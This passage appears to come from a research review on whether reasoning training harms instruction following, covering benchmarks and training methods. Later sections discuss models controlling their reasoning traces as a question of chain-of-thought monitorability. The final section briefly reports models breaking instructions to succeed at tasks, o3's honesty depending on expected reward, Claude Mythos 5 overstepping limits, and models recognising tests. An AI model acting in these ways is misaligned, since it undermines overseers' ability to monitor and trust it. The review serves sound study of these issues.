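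Part of this drop comes from the longer context. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 50-token instruction would receive 25% of it in a 200-token context, but only 2.3% once a 2,000-token trace was added. Attention would fall whether or not the model followed the instruction, so only the larger drop in the failures is evidence for the explanation. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) adds that attention weights are a misleading measure in trained models, because these models put much of their attention on a few tokens that carry no specific information.

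Xiang measured how a prompt fades more directly, by placing the same text after two different prompts and tracking the difference in the model's internal state. In trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, making the text ten times longer reduced the difference to between a fifth and about a quarter of its size in most layers. Increasing attention to the instruction improved compliance, though it also made the models echo the instruction, so attention probably plays some part. But the text in Xiang's measurements was unrelated to the prompts, whereas a reasoning trace can restate the instruction closer to the answer, as the traces for the poems and the evaluation form did.

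Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between trace length and compliance on IFEval, with correlations between −0.18 and +0.15 depending on the model. In Qwen3, longer traces went with slightly more success on precision instructions. These results suggest that distance is not the main problem, because longer traces would then go with worse compliance.

The point in the response where an instruction applies may matter more. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested whether models remember a format rule while working on another task. Compliance fell by as much as 50% for rules about the end of the response, but hardly fell for rules that apply at every word, such as "use no commas". An operator might therefore expect more trouble with "finish by listing the sources" than with "never mention competitors". But the comma result doesn't fit Senthil Kumar's, where thinking made Qwen3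 worse at avoiding commas.

### Forcing longer thinking

Fu and colleagues used budget forcing to lengthen the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, adding the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning. On MathIF's easiest problems, the share of constraints met fell steadily as they increased the number of forced continuations from two to eight. Compliance was also lower in responses with longer traces, but harder problems produce longer traces and lower compliance anyway. For example, Qwen3-32B met every constraint on 73% of the primary-school problems and 18% of the AIME problems.

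Budget forcing avoids that confusion, but it makes a model continue reasoning after it has finished, which the model may not have been trained to do usefully. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), budget forcing did not help Qwen3-8B on a test of which instruction to obey when several conflict.

Results are better when models think for longer in the way their developers intended. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, tested 11 models at different built-in thinking levels. On problems that mainly involve satisfying constraints, moving from low to medium thinking raised estimated ability by 0.17 on average, and moving to high raised it by another 0.21, on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3. The scores reflect answer quality as well as compliance, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that more thinking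 always makes a model worse at following instructions.

### Repeating the constraint

Fu and colleagues also tried to restore instruction following by adding "Wait" and repeating the constraint at the end of the trace, right before the answer. Across 420 prompts, Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29% (65 more prompts), while the share of correct answers fell from 70.00% to 63.81% (26 fewer).

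The weaker models' results suggest that the intervention itself caused much of the accuracy loss. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's correct answers fell from 51.90% to 30.00%, yet the share of constraints it met rose by less than a point. If greater compliance caused the loss, a model that became barely more compliant should have lost little accuracy. Adding "Wait" can also make a model continue past a finished solution and abandon a correct answer. A run with "Wait" but no repeated constraint would separate the effect of "Wait" from the effect of the constraint, and so would placing the constraint after the reasoning had ended. Without such a comparison, the six-point loss in Qwen3-32B isn't good evidence for the inherent trade-off that Fu and colleagues describe.

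Li and colleagues tried four remedies of their own, none of which changes the weights of the model that answers:

- **Worked examples.** They put corrected examples in the prompt. This backfired in many models, and Llama-3.1-70B fell from 77.3 to 44.5 on IFEval.
- **Self-reflection.** The model checks its answer against the constraints and revises it if necessary. This raised Qwen2.5-7B from 57.7 to 74.3 on IFEval, well above the 63.6 it scored without any reasoning. It lowered most models' scores on ComplexBench, and it requires a second pass.
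- **Letting the model choose.** The model decides whether a prompt calls for reasoning. It usually recognised the prompts where reasoning helped, but it also chose reasoning for many where it didn't.
- **A separate classifier.** A second model, trained for each model under test, predicts when reasoning will help. This recovered much of the loss in most models. But on IFEval, 10 of the 13 models still scored slightly lower than when they never reasoned at all.

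For simple format rules, turning thinking off often works as well as more elaborate remedies, but it isn't much use when the task needs reasoning. Self-reflection is more promising for those tasks because it applies extra reasoning to following the instructions, though only some models could use it well. Asking for shorter thinking is unreliable. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when the prompt asked for 256.

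### Instructions that go against trained habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models comply with harder requests, ones that conflict with what they usually learn in training. Its 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, cover eight kinds of these requests. For example, a model might have to write code without comments, give ten pieces of advice in a single unbroken paragraph, or answer exactly five of ten easy questions wrongly. Judge models scored the responses, with about 98% agreement with human experts.

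Thinking models did better overall. The thinking version of Qwen's 235-billion-parameter model scored 54.2 on the English questions, against 40.3 for the conversational version. Those two versions were trained differently, but Zhang and colleagues also found the advantage when they switched thinking on and off in one of ByteDance's Doubao models. They suggest that a thinking trace lets the model work out an unusual request and check a draft before answering.

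The results for deliberately wrong answers are particularly hard to reconcile with the structural view. The thinking version of the Qwen model scored 58.4 on these questions in English, while the conversational version scored only 21.9. Reasoning RL rewards correct answers, but it evidently didn't leave the model unable to give wrong ones when a user asked for them. However, the test involved no reward, so it doesn't show what the model would do if obeying made it fail a task.

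The one clear exception was on faulty questions, such as multiple-choice problems with no correct option, where the model was supposed to point out the fault. The thinking version scored 5.9 and the conversational version 34.8. In an example from another model, Claude 4 Opus with thinking on correctly calculated that an empty cup weighed 75 grams, found that this wasn't among the options, and chose 45. An outcome reward could teach this sort of habit, since a guess sometimes earns the reward and an objection never does. But it isn't strictly a failure to follow instructions, because the questions don't include an instruction to check for faults. It also isn't inevitable in reasoning models, as GPT-5 scored 60.0.

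### What a loss at inference means for the two views

In one respect, a loss that arises while the model is answering fits the view that the loss is temporary, because an operator can reduce it without retraining. The software around a model can restate the rules before the final answer, request a check, or turn thinking off for simple tasks. The loss also occurs without an outcome reward. Li and colleagues found it in conversational models that were only prompted to reason, so it can't by itself show that rewarding correct answers makes models worse at following instructions.

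The loss could still become structural in practice. Reasoning RL often lengthens traces because longer reasoning solves more problems, and if length itself weakened compliance, further training would bring back part of the loss. The evidence for this is mixed, since forced thinking reduced compliance but higher built-in thinking levels didn't. Most of the prompts were also short, single-turn requests. An agent that works for hours may write hundreds of thousands of tokens after its operator's instructions, and these experiments don't show whether restating the instructions along the way would keep it following them.

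Reminders also help only when the model has failed to retain an instruction. A model may retain a rule but break it because it blocks a correct result, and repeating the rule doesn't change which behaviour its training rewarded.

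## Experiments that train for reasoning and compliance together

Several research groups have trained small reasoning models to follow instructions while trying to preserve their math and programming ability. The best experiments raised compliance substantially and changed competition math scores by no more than about three points. Reasoning declined more when the training contained no math, or when the model learned by imitating another model's responses. Compliance also improved on some unfamiliar constraints, but less reliably on constraints that a program can't check.

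A model is on the Pareto frontier if no other model in the group beats it on either reasoning or compliance while at least matching it on the other. Under a fixed trade-off, training can only move a model along the frontier, so it gains compliance by losing reasoning. If compliance rises while reasoning holds steady, the original model was short of the frontier, and better training could have avoided some of its loss of compliance. The improved model may still face a trade-off, at a higher level of both abilities.

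### How PARIF works

In *PARIF*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three reasoning models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, in two stages of RL. They first compiled 108 templates for constraints that a program can check, covering length, keywords, wording, language, format, and how a response begins or ends, and attached combinations of these to ordinary questions.

**Stage I** uses 16,000 everyday questions with checkable constraints and no mathematics. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and each response earns:

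reward = quality × average over the constraints of (weight × 1 if met, 0 if not)

A 32-billion-parameter language model judges quality. It first checks for known tricks that fool the checker, then checks whether the response answers the original question. A response that meets every constraint without answering the question therefore gets no reward. A constraint's weight is 1 if none of the 16 responses meets it and falls to 0.7 if all of them do, so the model being trained gains more from learning the constraints it still breaks.

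**Stage II** uses 5,000 mathematics problems, each with one constraint, and 5,000 general questions with constraints that only a language model can judge, such as tone. The reward is now all or nothing, so a correct solution that breaks its constraint earns zero, as does a compliant solution with a wrong answer.

Stage II also changes the reward for the reasoning trace. Mu and colleagues calculate a consistency score, which is the average probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer after writing the trace. Answer tokens receive the ordinary reward, while trace tokens receive that reward multiplied by the consistency score. If two successful responses have scores of 0.95 and 0.80, training favours the first one's reasoning. This is meant to prevent the model from planning a compliant answer and then writing a different one. When Mu and colleagues swapped answers between traces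 written for the same IFBench prompt, Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 0.91 to 0.80, so the score partly reflects the connection between a plan and its answer.

### What the models gained and lost

The table compares PARIF with three other ways of training Qwen3-8B. *Light-IF*, by Wang, Wen and colleagues, uses RL to train only on instruction following. IFDecorator is also an RL method for instruction following. For the third, Mu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on responses that a 235-billion-parameter model wrote to PARIF's prompts.

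| Version of Qwen3-8B | IFEval | IFBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 83.7 | 31.0 | 74.3 | 67.3 | 51.4 |
| PARIF, after Stage I | 88.9 | 35.0 | 68.4 | 60.1 | 55.8 |
| PARIF, after Stage II | 89.8 | 39.1 | 74.5 | 65.1 | 56.8 |
| Light-IF | 89.4 | 40.1 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 51.7 |
| IFDecorator | 85.5 | 26.2 | 74.2 | 65.0 | 54.9 |
| Imitation of a larger model | 85.4 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 52.9 | 46.6 |

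Compliance rose in Stage I while the AIME 2025 score fell by seven points, but mathematics recovered most of the way in Stage II as compliance continued to rise. The model seems to have forgotten some mathematics because it was no longer being trained on it, rather than through a trade-off with compliance. On the transient view, the same kind of forgetting causes the loss of compliance.

The completed model scored 2.2 points lower on AIME 2025 than before training, which is less than one problem out of 30, averaged over 16 attempts. A small loss could still be real, and the gain in general ability that Mu and colleagues report doesn't rule it out. Their average over six tests rose from 73.0 to 74.1, but nearly all of the increase came from programming and writing quality, and the three mathematics scores fell slightly on balance. When they resampled the tests 1,000 times, PARIF was on the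 frontier every time, but the 95% interval for the 8B model's general ability ran from 0.99 to 1.05 times its starting level, which is compatible with no change. Resampling the tests also doesn't measure how much the results would vary if they trained the model again.

Light-IF matched PARIF's compliance but lost almost six points on AIME 2024. Imitation lost 20 points on AIME 2024 and improved compliance less than PARIF did with the same prompts. These large differences suggest that much of the apparent trade-off comes from how developers train the model.

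The consistency score seems to have contributed less than the paper suggests. With an ordinary outcome reward in Stage II instead, the model scored 40.5 on IFBench and 71.3 on AIME 2024, so the consistency score helped mathematics but not compliance with unfamiliar constraints. Mu and colleagues report an average of 56.4 over four tests for this variant, compared with 59.9 for full PARIF. However, the variant's four published scores average 58.6, which reduces PARIF's advantage from 3.5 points to 1.3.

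Their claim to surpass conversational models of the same size also needs correcting. They report an IFEval score of 33.1 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but other groups measured about 73. Their own 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.7 on the strict measure and 74.7 on the loose one, which is roughly level with that higher figure. Its strict score still improved greatly from an initial 58.0.

The weak structural view could still be true despite these results. A fair test of how much compliance training reduces reasoning ability would compare PARIF with a copy of the same model that received the same total amount of training, all of it on mathematics. Mu and colleagues didn't train such a copy. They also removed constraints that conflicted with the question, and for mathematics they chose constraint types that were unlikely to cause conflicts. The experiment therefore shows that a small model can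 learn to follow mostly neutral instructions with little loss of reasoning ability, but it doesn't test instructions that make reasoning harder.

### Training without a stronger judge

PARIF relies on a larger model to judge quality and tone. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) replaces that judge with one built from the trained model's own responses. The method starts with a request and adds constraints one at a time. For example, the first version might ask for a product description, and the second might add that it should imitate a particular author. The model's response to the second version probably has that style and its response to the first probably doesn't, so the pair can be used to train a small classifier to recognise the style without anyone labelling the responses.

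During RL, the classifier estimates the probability that a response meets each constraint of this kind, while a program checks the countable ones. The reward is the average score across all the constraints. On 50 groups of responses that people had ranked, the classifier's rank correlation with the human rankings was 0.61, lower than the 0.73 of a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. But the classifier took 0.3 seconds per group, and the larger model took 35.7.

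Ren, He and colleagues mixed about 13,600 instruction prompts with 6,400 mathematics and science questions, which earned a reward for correct answers. The results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B were:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (loose) | 61.7 | 71.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2 | 49.9 |
| AIME 2025 | 38.7 | 36.0 |
| FOLIO (logic) | 69.5 | 71.9 |
| Average of six general tests | 52.0 | 52.0 |

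The average doesn't show that performance fell slightly in competition mathematics and improved slightly in logic. The result for Qwen3-8B under PARIF was similar, and two small losses in competition mathematics are more suggestive than one. But PARIF raised this same 7-billion-parameter model's AIME 2025 score by 3.8 points, so compliance training doesn't always weaken competition mathematics.

### Teaching models to reason about constraints

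Another approach is to improve how a model reasons about its instructions. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models*, argue that reasoning often fails to help because the model merely paraphrases the request. Wang, Wen and colleagues call the same habit lazy reasoning. In their example, a user wants a ten-sentence article in which the third word of the fourth sentence is "light" or "lights". Qwen3-32B wrote in its reasoning trace that it would check every requirement, while the Light-IF model drafted the sentence, counted its words, found that the third word was wrong and rewrote the sentence.

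Qin and colleagues reward a response according to the constraints it meets, with a bonus for meeting all of them and a penalty for meeting none. To avoid reinforcing reasoning that makes answers worse, they also have the model answer each prompt without reasoning, and they skip the prompt in training if the best response with reasoning scores below the worst one without it. The model also imitates expert responses during RL, which keeps its writing from deteriorating as it tries to satisfy more constraints.

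The method helped small models most. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's average over seven instruction-following tests rose from 50.6 to 62.4, while the 7-billion-parameter version's rose only from 72.6 to 73.4. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 67.0 to 4.1 because the model learned to reason endlessly without producing a usable answer. So the method isn't dependable across model families, even where it involves no trade-off.

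Their comparison of training data bears more directly on the dispute. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on different mixtures and tested each with reasoning:

| Training data | IFEval | Average of seven compliance tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5 | 68.3 |
| Mathematics only | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Constraints only | 72.3 | 64.8 |
| Equal mixture | 70.1 | 73.4 |

Training on mathematics alone made the model more compliant, and training on constraints alone made it less compliant on average. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that learning mathematics inevitably weakens instruction following. However, the untrained model scored 72.6 when it answered without reasoning, so the mathematics training may mostly have undone the harm from reasoning badly. Only the copies trained with constraints had the two safeguards, so the data may not explain the whole difference. IFEval scores differ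 by less than three points, so most of this would not have shown up on IFEval.

### Distillation from several teachers

A developer can also train for each skill separately and combine the results. Yang and colleagues did this in Nemotron-Cascade 2 with multi-domain on-policy distillation, in which the strongest checkpoints for different skills teach one student. The mathematics teacher was the model before any RL. A second teacher had gone through preference training, and a third through IF-RL and a stage that covered science questions, tool use and structured output.

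The student writes a response to a prompt, and the teacher for that kind of prompt calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token. The advantage of a token is:

advantage = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the student gave a token a 20% chance and the teacher gave it 60%, the advantage is +1.10 and training makes that token more likely. If the teacher gave it 5%, the advantage is −1.39 and training makes it less likely. When the two agree, the advantage is zero. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but this method gives each token its own, so the student learns more from each response. The student also learns from its own text, which avoids the sudden change of style that imitation can cause.

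Yang and colleagues compared this method with the usual RL for two of the skills:

| Test | Before | After distillation | After RL for that skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.9 | 92.0 (30 steps) | 91.0 (25 steps) |
| ArenaHard v2, hard prompts | 71.5 | 85.5 (52 steps) | 80.7 (160 steps) |
| ArenaHard v2, creative writing | 40.6 | 71.0 (52 steps) | 71.2 (160 steps) |

The AIME comparison used only mathematics prompts, so it doesn't show how much the student would improve at mathematics while learning other skills. Yang and colleagues didn't publish instruction-following scores from immediately before and after distillation, so the nearly identical IFBench scores after IF-RL and at the end of training show only that the pipeline as a whole preserved compliance.

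They needed the extra stage because careful ordering "does not fully eliminate capability drift as the number of training environments increases." This supports the weak structural view better than any single drop in a score, because it suggests that models need more repair as developers train them to do more. But the repair took little work here, and the teachers came from earlier stages, so they needed no extra training.

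Distillation had limits. When Yang and colleagues ran preference training with thinking both on and off, instruction following fell so far that they couldn't fully recover the earlier gains. They avoided the problem by running preference training only with thinking on. Developers can avoid such a conflict if they spot it in time, but they can't count on a later training stage to undo its effects.

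### When teachers pull in opposite directions

Yang and colleagues had the prompts that had produced their teachers' skills, but a company that adapts someone else's model usually doesn't. Chen, Ou and colleagues (2026) studied that situation in *Counteraction-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for General Capability Recovery with Domain Preservation*. They tried to restore the general abilities of two specialised models, one for medical questions and one for role-play. For each, the original model taught general skills and the specialised model taught its speciality. They used 10,000 public prompts for the general skills because the original training data were unavailable.

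In both experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the dot product between the two teachers' updates was mostly negative throughout training, which means the updates partly opposed each other. Suppose that one update improves general skills, another preserves medical skill, and both have length 1. If their dot product is −0.5, adding them makes half as much progress on general skills as the first update alone.

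Their remedy alternates three updates for general skills with one for the speciality. It also concentrates on responses where student and teacher disagree most, and doubles the strength of the general corrections. The IFEval scores were:

| Model | Original | Specialised | Ordinary distillation | Their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 84.7 | 49.0 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Role-play | 83.2 | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.4 |

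The medical model regained less than a third of its lost compliance, while the role-play model regained about four-fifths. Neither lost its speciality. The medical model averaged 54.7 on medical questions, compared with 54.5 before the repair. The updates therefore conflicted, but the final scores showed no visible trade-off. The medical model remained far below the frontier set by the original model's compliance and the specialist's medical skill, which no training combined.

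Poor prompt coverage may explain the failure, since the public prompts didn't target instruction following. The medical model had also gone through both fine-tuning and RL, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the initial loss. On its own, separating the updates added only 1.4 points to the medical model's average over nine general tests and 0.4 to the role-play model's. These modest gains aren't surprising, because small alternating steps add up to roughly the same change in the model as mixed ones.

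### Do the gains extend to unfamiliar instructions?

The joint-training methods differ in how well their gains extend to the unfamiliar constraints in IFBench, the test from Pyatkin and colleagues. PARIF raised Qwen3-8B's score by 6.1 points on IFEval and 8.1 on IFBench. IFDecorator raised the same model's score by 1.8 points on IFEval but lowered it by 4.8 on IFBench.

Constraints that require judgement are a harder test. CFBench has 1,000 Chinese prompts based on realistic uses, and a language model grades the responses. PARIF raised the share of these prompts on which Qwen3-8B met every constraint from 66% to 67%, and raised the weaker 7-billion-parameter model's share from 40% to 49%. The method can therefore carry over to such prompts, but it added almost nothing for the model that already did fairly well. Ren, He and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model gained ten points on IFEval,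 but only 5.5 on ComplexBench and 1.8 on Collie, two tests whose constraints differ from those in its training.

What the reward measures seems to matter a lot. *VerIF* computes its reward using both programs and a language-model judge. Removing the judge lowered the trained model's CFBench score from 72 to 59 and its IFEval score from 84.5 to 74.7. Developers who want a model to follow instructions about tone or content probably have to include some of those instructions in training. This fits the concern that RL neglects whatever the reward doesn't measure.

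A model can also satisfy the checker with a worse answer. Pyatkin and colleagues recommend adding a reward for human preference to prevent this, and the joint-training results suggest that rewarding quality helps. PARIF multiplies its reward by a quality score, and Qwen3-8B's writing score rose from 7.5 to 7.8 out of 10. Light-IF's RL rewards meeting constraints and response length, and the writing score fell to 6.8. Ren, He and colleagues' method, which has no separate quality score for writing, lowered another 8-billion-parameter model's score from 7.6 to 7.1 but slightly raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score.

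Leading models scored below 50% on IFBench in mid-2025. By June 2026, the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, an independent test, was 83.3%, for Grok 4.3 at its medium setting. Grok 4.20 with reasoning and MiniMax-M3 both scored 82.9%. Developers have released stronger models since then, but these scores already show that models with strong reasoning can follow unusual format rules most of the time.

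Reasoning may be necessary for the highest instruction-following scores. Drayson (2026), in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, tested NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which scored 69.7 on IFBench with reasoning on and 37.4 with it off. The gap on IFEval was much smaller (90.2 against 79.9), perhaps because IFBench's constraints are less familiar and need more planning. Drayson then fine-tuned the model for Welsh, British culture and computer use, mixing in examples of its earlier behaviour. Its IFBench score with reasoning rose to 73.8, and its score on school-level mathematics stayed at about 94.

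However, high IFBench scores are becoming harder to interpret. Nemotron-Cascade 2 activates only 3 billion parameters per token, yet its reported 82.9% equals Grok 4.20's score. For such a small model, much of that score probably comes from training on similar constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the test's constraints might seem unnatural or contrived. A model that scores 83% still breaks at least one rule on about one prompt in six, and an operator can infer little from the score about how often it would break a rule that no program can check.

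## Instructions about the reasoning itself

Users can also give instructions about the reasoning trace, such as which language to use or how many words to write. Most reasoning models follow such instructions much less often in the trace than in the answer. Much of this gap seems to come from a lack of training, because models fail to follow even instructions that don't make the task harder, and targeted training raises compliance sharply. RL lowered compliance in the trace of one small model, but a recent OpenAI model's compliance in the trace rose during RL.

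The trace is a useful test because late training stages mostly score the final answer. If those stages teach a model to follow instructions in general, its traces should become more compliant too, but they should lag behind if the model only learns to write answers that pass a check. A low score in the trace doesn't necessarily show a loss. Conversational models don't write a separate trace, so there is no earlier level of compliance to compare with, and only measurements taken during training can show a fall.

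### ReasonIF

*ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025; later published in the 2026 ACL Findings) pairs 300 questions with instructions about the reasoning trace. The questions range from primary-school word problems to AIME problems and graduate-level science. The six kinds of instruction are to reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with an exact disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, and use no commas.

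They tested six open models with 14 to 671 billion parameters. For comparison, they also asked each model to write out its reasoning in the answer and follow the same instruction there. On average, the models complied in 57.3% of answers but only 15.6% of traces. The best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, complied in 78.7% of answers and 25.0% of traces. The comparison somewhat favours answers, because a model has usually solved the problem in an unrestricted trace before it writes its answer.

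Even 15.6% probably overstates how much the instructions influenced the models. Of the 52 prompts that specified a language, 14 specified English, and GPT-OSS-120B would meet the word limits a fifth of the time even if it ignored them. A model with traces of similar length that always reasoned in English and ignored every instruction would score about 8%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 11%. None of the six models ever followed the instructions to use JSON or capitals.

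DeepSeek-R1, however, reasoned in the requested language every time. During RL, DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language, so R1 did best on the instruction closest to what DeepSeek had trained it to do. Its overall score was no higher than 25%, which means it followed fewer than one in ten of the other instructions. This is only one model, but the transient view predicts this pattern.

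Compliance in the trace was lower on harder problems. In all six models, accuracy correlated positively with trace compliance across the five sources of questions, with an average correlation of 0.78. Each correlation is based on only five points, so the agreement between models is more convincing than any single figure. For the best model, the gap between compliance in answers and in traces shrank from 69.8 points on primary-school problems to 26.2 on AIME problems, which suggests that compliance fell even faster in its answers than in its traces.

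When Kwon and colleagues told models that their reasoning traces had broken an instruction and let them try again, compliance rose by 16.6 points on average, but no model reached 45%. The gain was largest for word limits, partly because the models often wrote shorter traces on the second attempt anyway.

### How compliance changes during RL

*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also found that models follow instructions less well in their traces than in their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions about its trace, such as to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome", only 5% of the time. The paper's test, CoT-Control, has over 13,000 tasks. Each adds an instruction about the trace to a problem from an existing test of science, general knowledge, tool use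 or programming.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the leading models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4% at controlling their chains of thought. The models often understood the instruction and wrote in the trace that they were breaking it, but continued to do so.

Larger models complied more often. Compliance fell with harder problems, longer thinking and more RL. Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math learned mathematics by RL straight from a base model, and checkpoints from that run show its compliance falling by more than a factor of ten. The run included no fine-tuning on another model's solutions, so imitation can't explain the fall. This is stronger evidence that RL itself can cause a loss than the IFEval experiments provide, since scores barely moved in those.

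But RL usually makes traces longer, which could cause the fall even if the model gives instructions as much weight as before. An instruction to use only lowercase letters applies to every sentence in the trace. If a model gets each sentence right 98% of the time, a trace of 20 sentences will fully comply 67% of the time, but a trace of 140 sentences only 6%.

OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that length can have an effect this large. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Sol complied in 16.1% of traces with 750 to 1,250 tokens. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported 1.3% for traces of around 5,000 tokens. The two versions of the test differed slightly, and longer traces tend to come from harder problems. But if RL made the Olmo model's traces several times longer, length could account for most of its tenfold fall in compliance. An outcome reward would still be the cause,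 but a developer could reduce the loss by limiting trace length.

RL does not always lower compliance in the trace. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, complied 60.9% of the time in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The improvement held across three sets of questions and eight kinds of instruction. Astra could solve a physics problem while alternating between capital and lowercase letters throughout the trace.

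Astra's compliance rose especially during RL, unlike that of OpenAI's previous models. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that its training put no significant direct pressure on the content of traces, and it was still investigating the cause of the rise when it published the system card. In November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that RL and training on model-generated data can both increase this kind of compliance. RL can therefore raise or lower compliance in the trace, even when the developer isn't trying to change it.

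### Pressure from the reward or lack of practice

On the structural view, traces are hard to control because an outcome reward favours whatever reasoning leads to a correct answer. A tight word limit on the trace may cut steps the model needs, and an instruction to write in capitals may force it to reason in a form it has rarely seen. This would explain why compliance is lower on harder problems, where the model depends more on its trace.

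It could also help explain Astra. OpenAI found that compliance rose along with the ability to answer without a trace. When a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, following an instruction about the trace doesn't affect whether it solves the problem. If this is the reason, more capable models will follow trace instructions on problems they find easy but may still break them on problems at the limit of their ability.

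However, interference with problem-solving can't explain some of the worst failures. An instruction to end the trace with a fixed disclaimer takes effect only after the reasoning is finished, so following it should hardly affect the solution. Yet GPT-OSS-20B never followed it in Kwon and colleagues' test. More likely, training never taught the model that instructions apply to its trace. Kwon and colleagues similarly suggest that developers use large-scale RL to improve reasoning but give little attention to the traces themselves.

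Transcripts in OpenAI's system card fit this explanation. When a prompt told GPT-5.5 to alternate capital and lowercase letters in its trace, the model spent much of the trace discussing, in ordinary prose, how or whether to comply. It used the trace to think about the instruction but didn't apply the instruction there.

### Training models to comply in the trace

If lack of practice is the main problem, training on instructions about the reasoning trace should fix it without much harm to reasoning. Kwon and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on its own traces, rewritten to follow the instructions. After 238 examples, compliance rose from 11% to 27%, while accuracy fell from 77% to 73%. After another 715 examples, compliance reached 44%, but accuracy fell to 68%. They attribute the lower accuracy to overfitting, because the training questions were quite different from the test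 questions.

A later experiment got much higher compliance with a smaller tradeoff. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* corrects a trace at the first point where it breaks the instruction. If Qwen3-32B starts reasoning in English when the user asked for Chinese, an editor (a program or another language model) replaces the first wrong words with Chinese ones, and Qwen continues from there. This repeats until the trace complies. The model then trains only on producing the replacement text, which averages fewer than two tokens per correction. A penalty discourages it from changing the rest of its reasoning.

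The experiment compared two versions of this method against fine-tuning on complete traces and against GRPO that rewarded compliance in the trace. The unfamiliar instructions in the table include placing a draft answer between tags and comparing two approaches before choosing one. Scores are percentages.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | ReasonIF | Unfamiliar trace instructions | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
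| None | 13 | 2 | 61 |
| Fine-tuning on GPT-5's responses | 92 | 63 | 43 |
| Fine-tuning on its own corrected traces | 40 | 5 | 61 |
| GRPO with a reward for compliance | 64 | 30 | 60 |
| Edits from a fixed set of traces | 87 | 68 | 57 |
| Edits updated as the model learns | 97 | 34 | 59 |

Before this training, Qwen3-32B had already been through the late stages that raised its IFEval score to 85.0, yet it followed only 13% of ReasonIF's instructions about its reasoning traces. Its ability to follow instructions in its answers had evidently not extended to its traces. But the skill was easy to teach, and the two-point loss in mathematics under the most successful method is within the sampling error of a 400-problem test. This result is hard to reconcile with the strong structural view.

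GRPO, the same kind of algorithm that teaches models mathematics, raised compliance from 13% to 64% when the reward measured compliance, with almost no change in olympiad mathematics scores. Accuracy on the easier ReasonIF questions fell from 96% to 91%, perhaps because this reward didn't measure correctness. The mathematics scores come from prompts without any trace instruction, so they show that the model kept its underlying ability, but not how well it can solve olympiad problems while obeying an instruction that makes reasoning harder.

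The results on unfamiliar instructions give some support to the weak structural view. Updating the edits raised compliance with the trained instructions to 97%, but the model followed only 34% of the new ones. With a fixed set of edits, it followed 68% of the new instructions but lost four points in mathematics. The updated edits probably transferred less well because they concentrated on the model's few remaining mistakes with the six trained instructions, while the fixed set kept covering its original, wider range of failures. Training on a wider variety of trace instructions might improve transfer, but these results don't show that one round of training would cover whatever an operator might ask for.

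Control over the trace could also help a model obey instructions about its answer. In another experiment, Qwen3-32B learned to draft a response, review it against the user's constraint and revise it if necessary, and it followed this procedure 92% of the time. On IFEval prompts with a single constraint, its accuracy rose from 85% to 96% for the kinds of constraint used in training and went from 93% to 91% for other kinds. The main weakness was the review, since the model flagged and revised only 18% of the drafts that broke a constraint. Training a model to check its work is therefore not enough if it can't recognise its mistakes.

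### Why developers may not want to fix it

Kwon and colleagues regard poor compliance in the trace as a defect, because users may want to limit the cost of reasoning or read it in their own language. The ICML paper argues the opposite, because developers read traces to check for misbehaviour and can trust them more if models have little control over what the traces contain. OpenAI calls low compliance "a feature, not a bug" and has committed not to train directly on the content of its frontier models' traces. Improving compliance the way that worked on Qwen3-32B would break that commitment.

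A low score for following instructions about the reasoning trace is therefore poor evidence that a developer couldn't raise that score. OpenAI now measures this compliance in each new frontier model as a warning sign and is looking for ways to reverse Astra's increase in future training runs. If it succeeds, later models may follow instructions about their reasoning less often while still following instructions about their answers well.

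## Tests in which obeying an instruction costs the model success

Even finished models often break an instruction when obeying it means failing the task. Explicit prohibitions reduce violations sharply on short tasks but much less on long ones. In OpenAI's o3, reasoning RL seems to have made honest behaviour depend more on what the model predicted would earn reward, which fits the structural view. Anthropic's newer models overstep their limits far less often than Claude Mythos 5 did, which favours the transient view. But they also more often identify a situation as a possible test, and OpenAI's newer models have moved in the opposite direction.

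### What neutral instructions leave out

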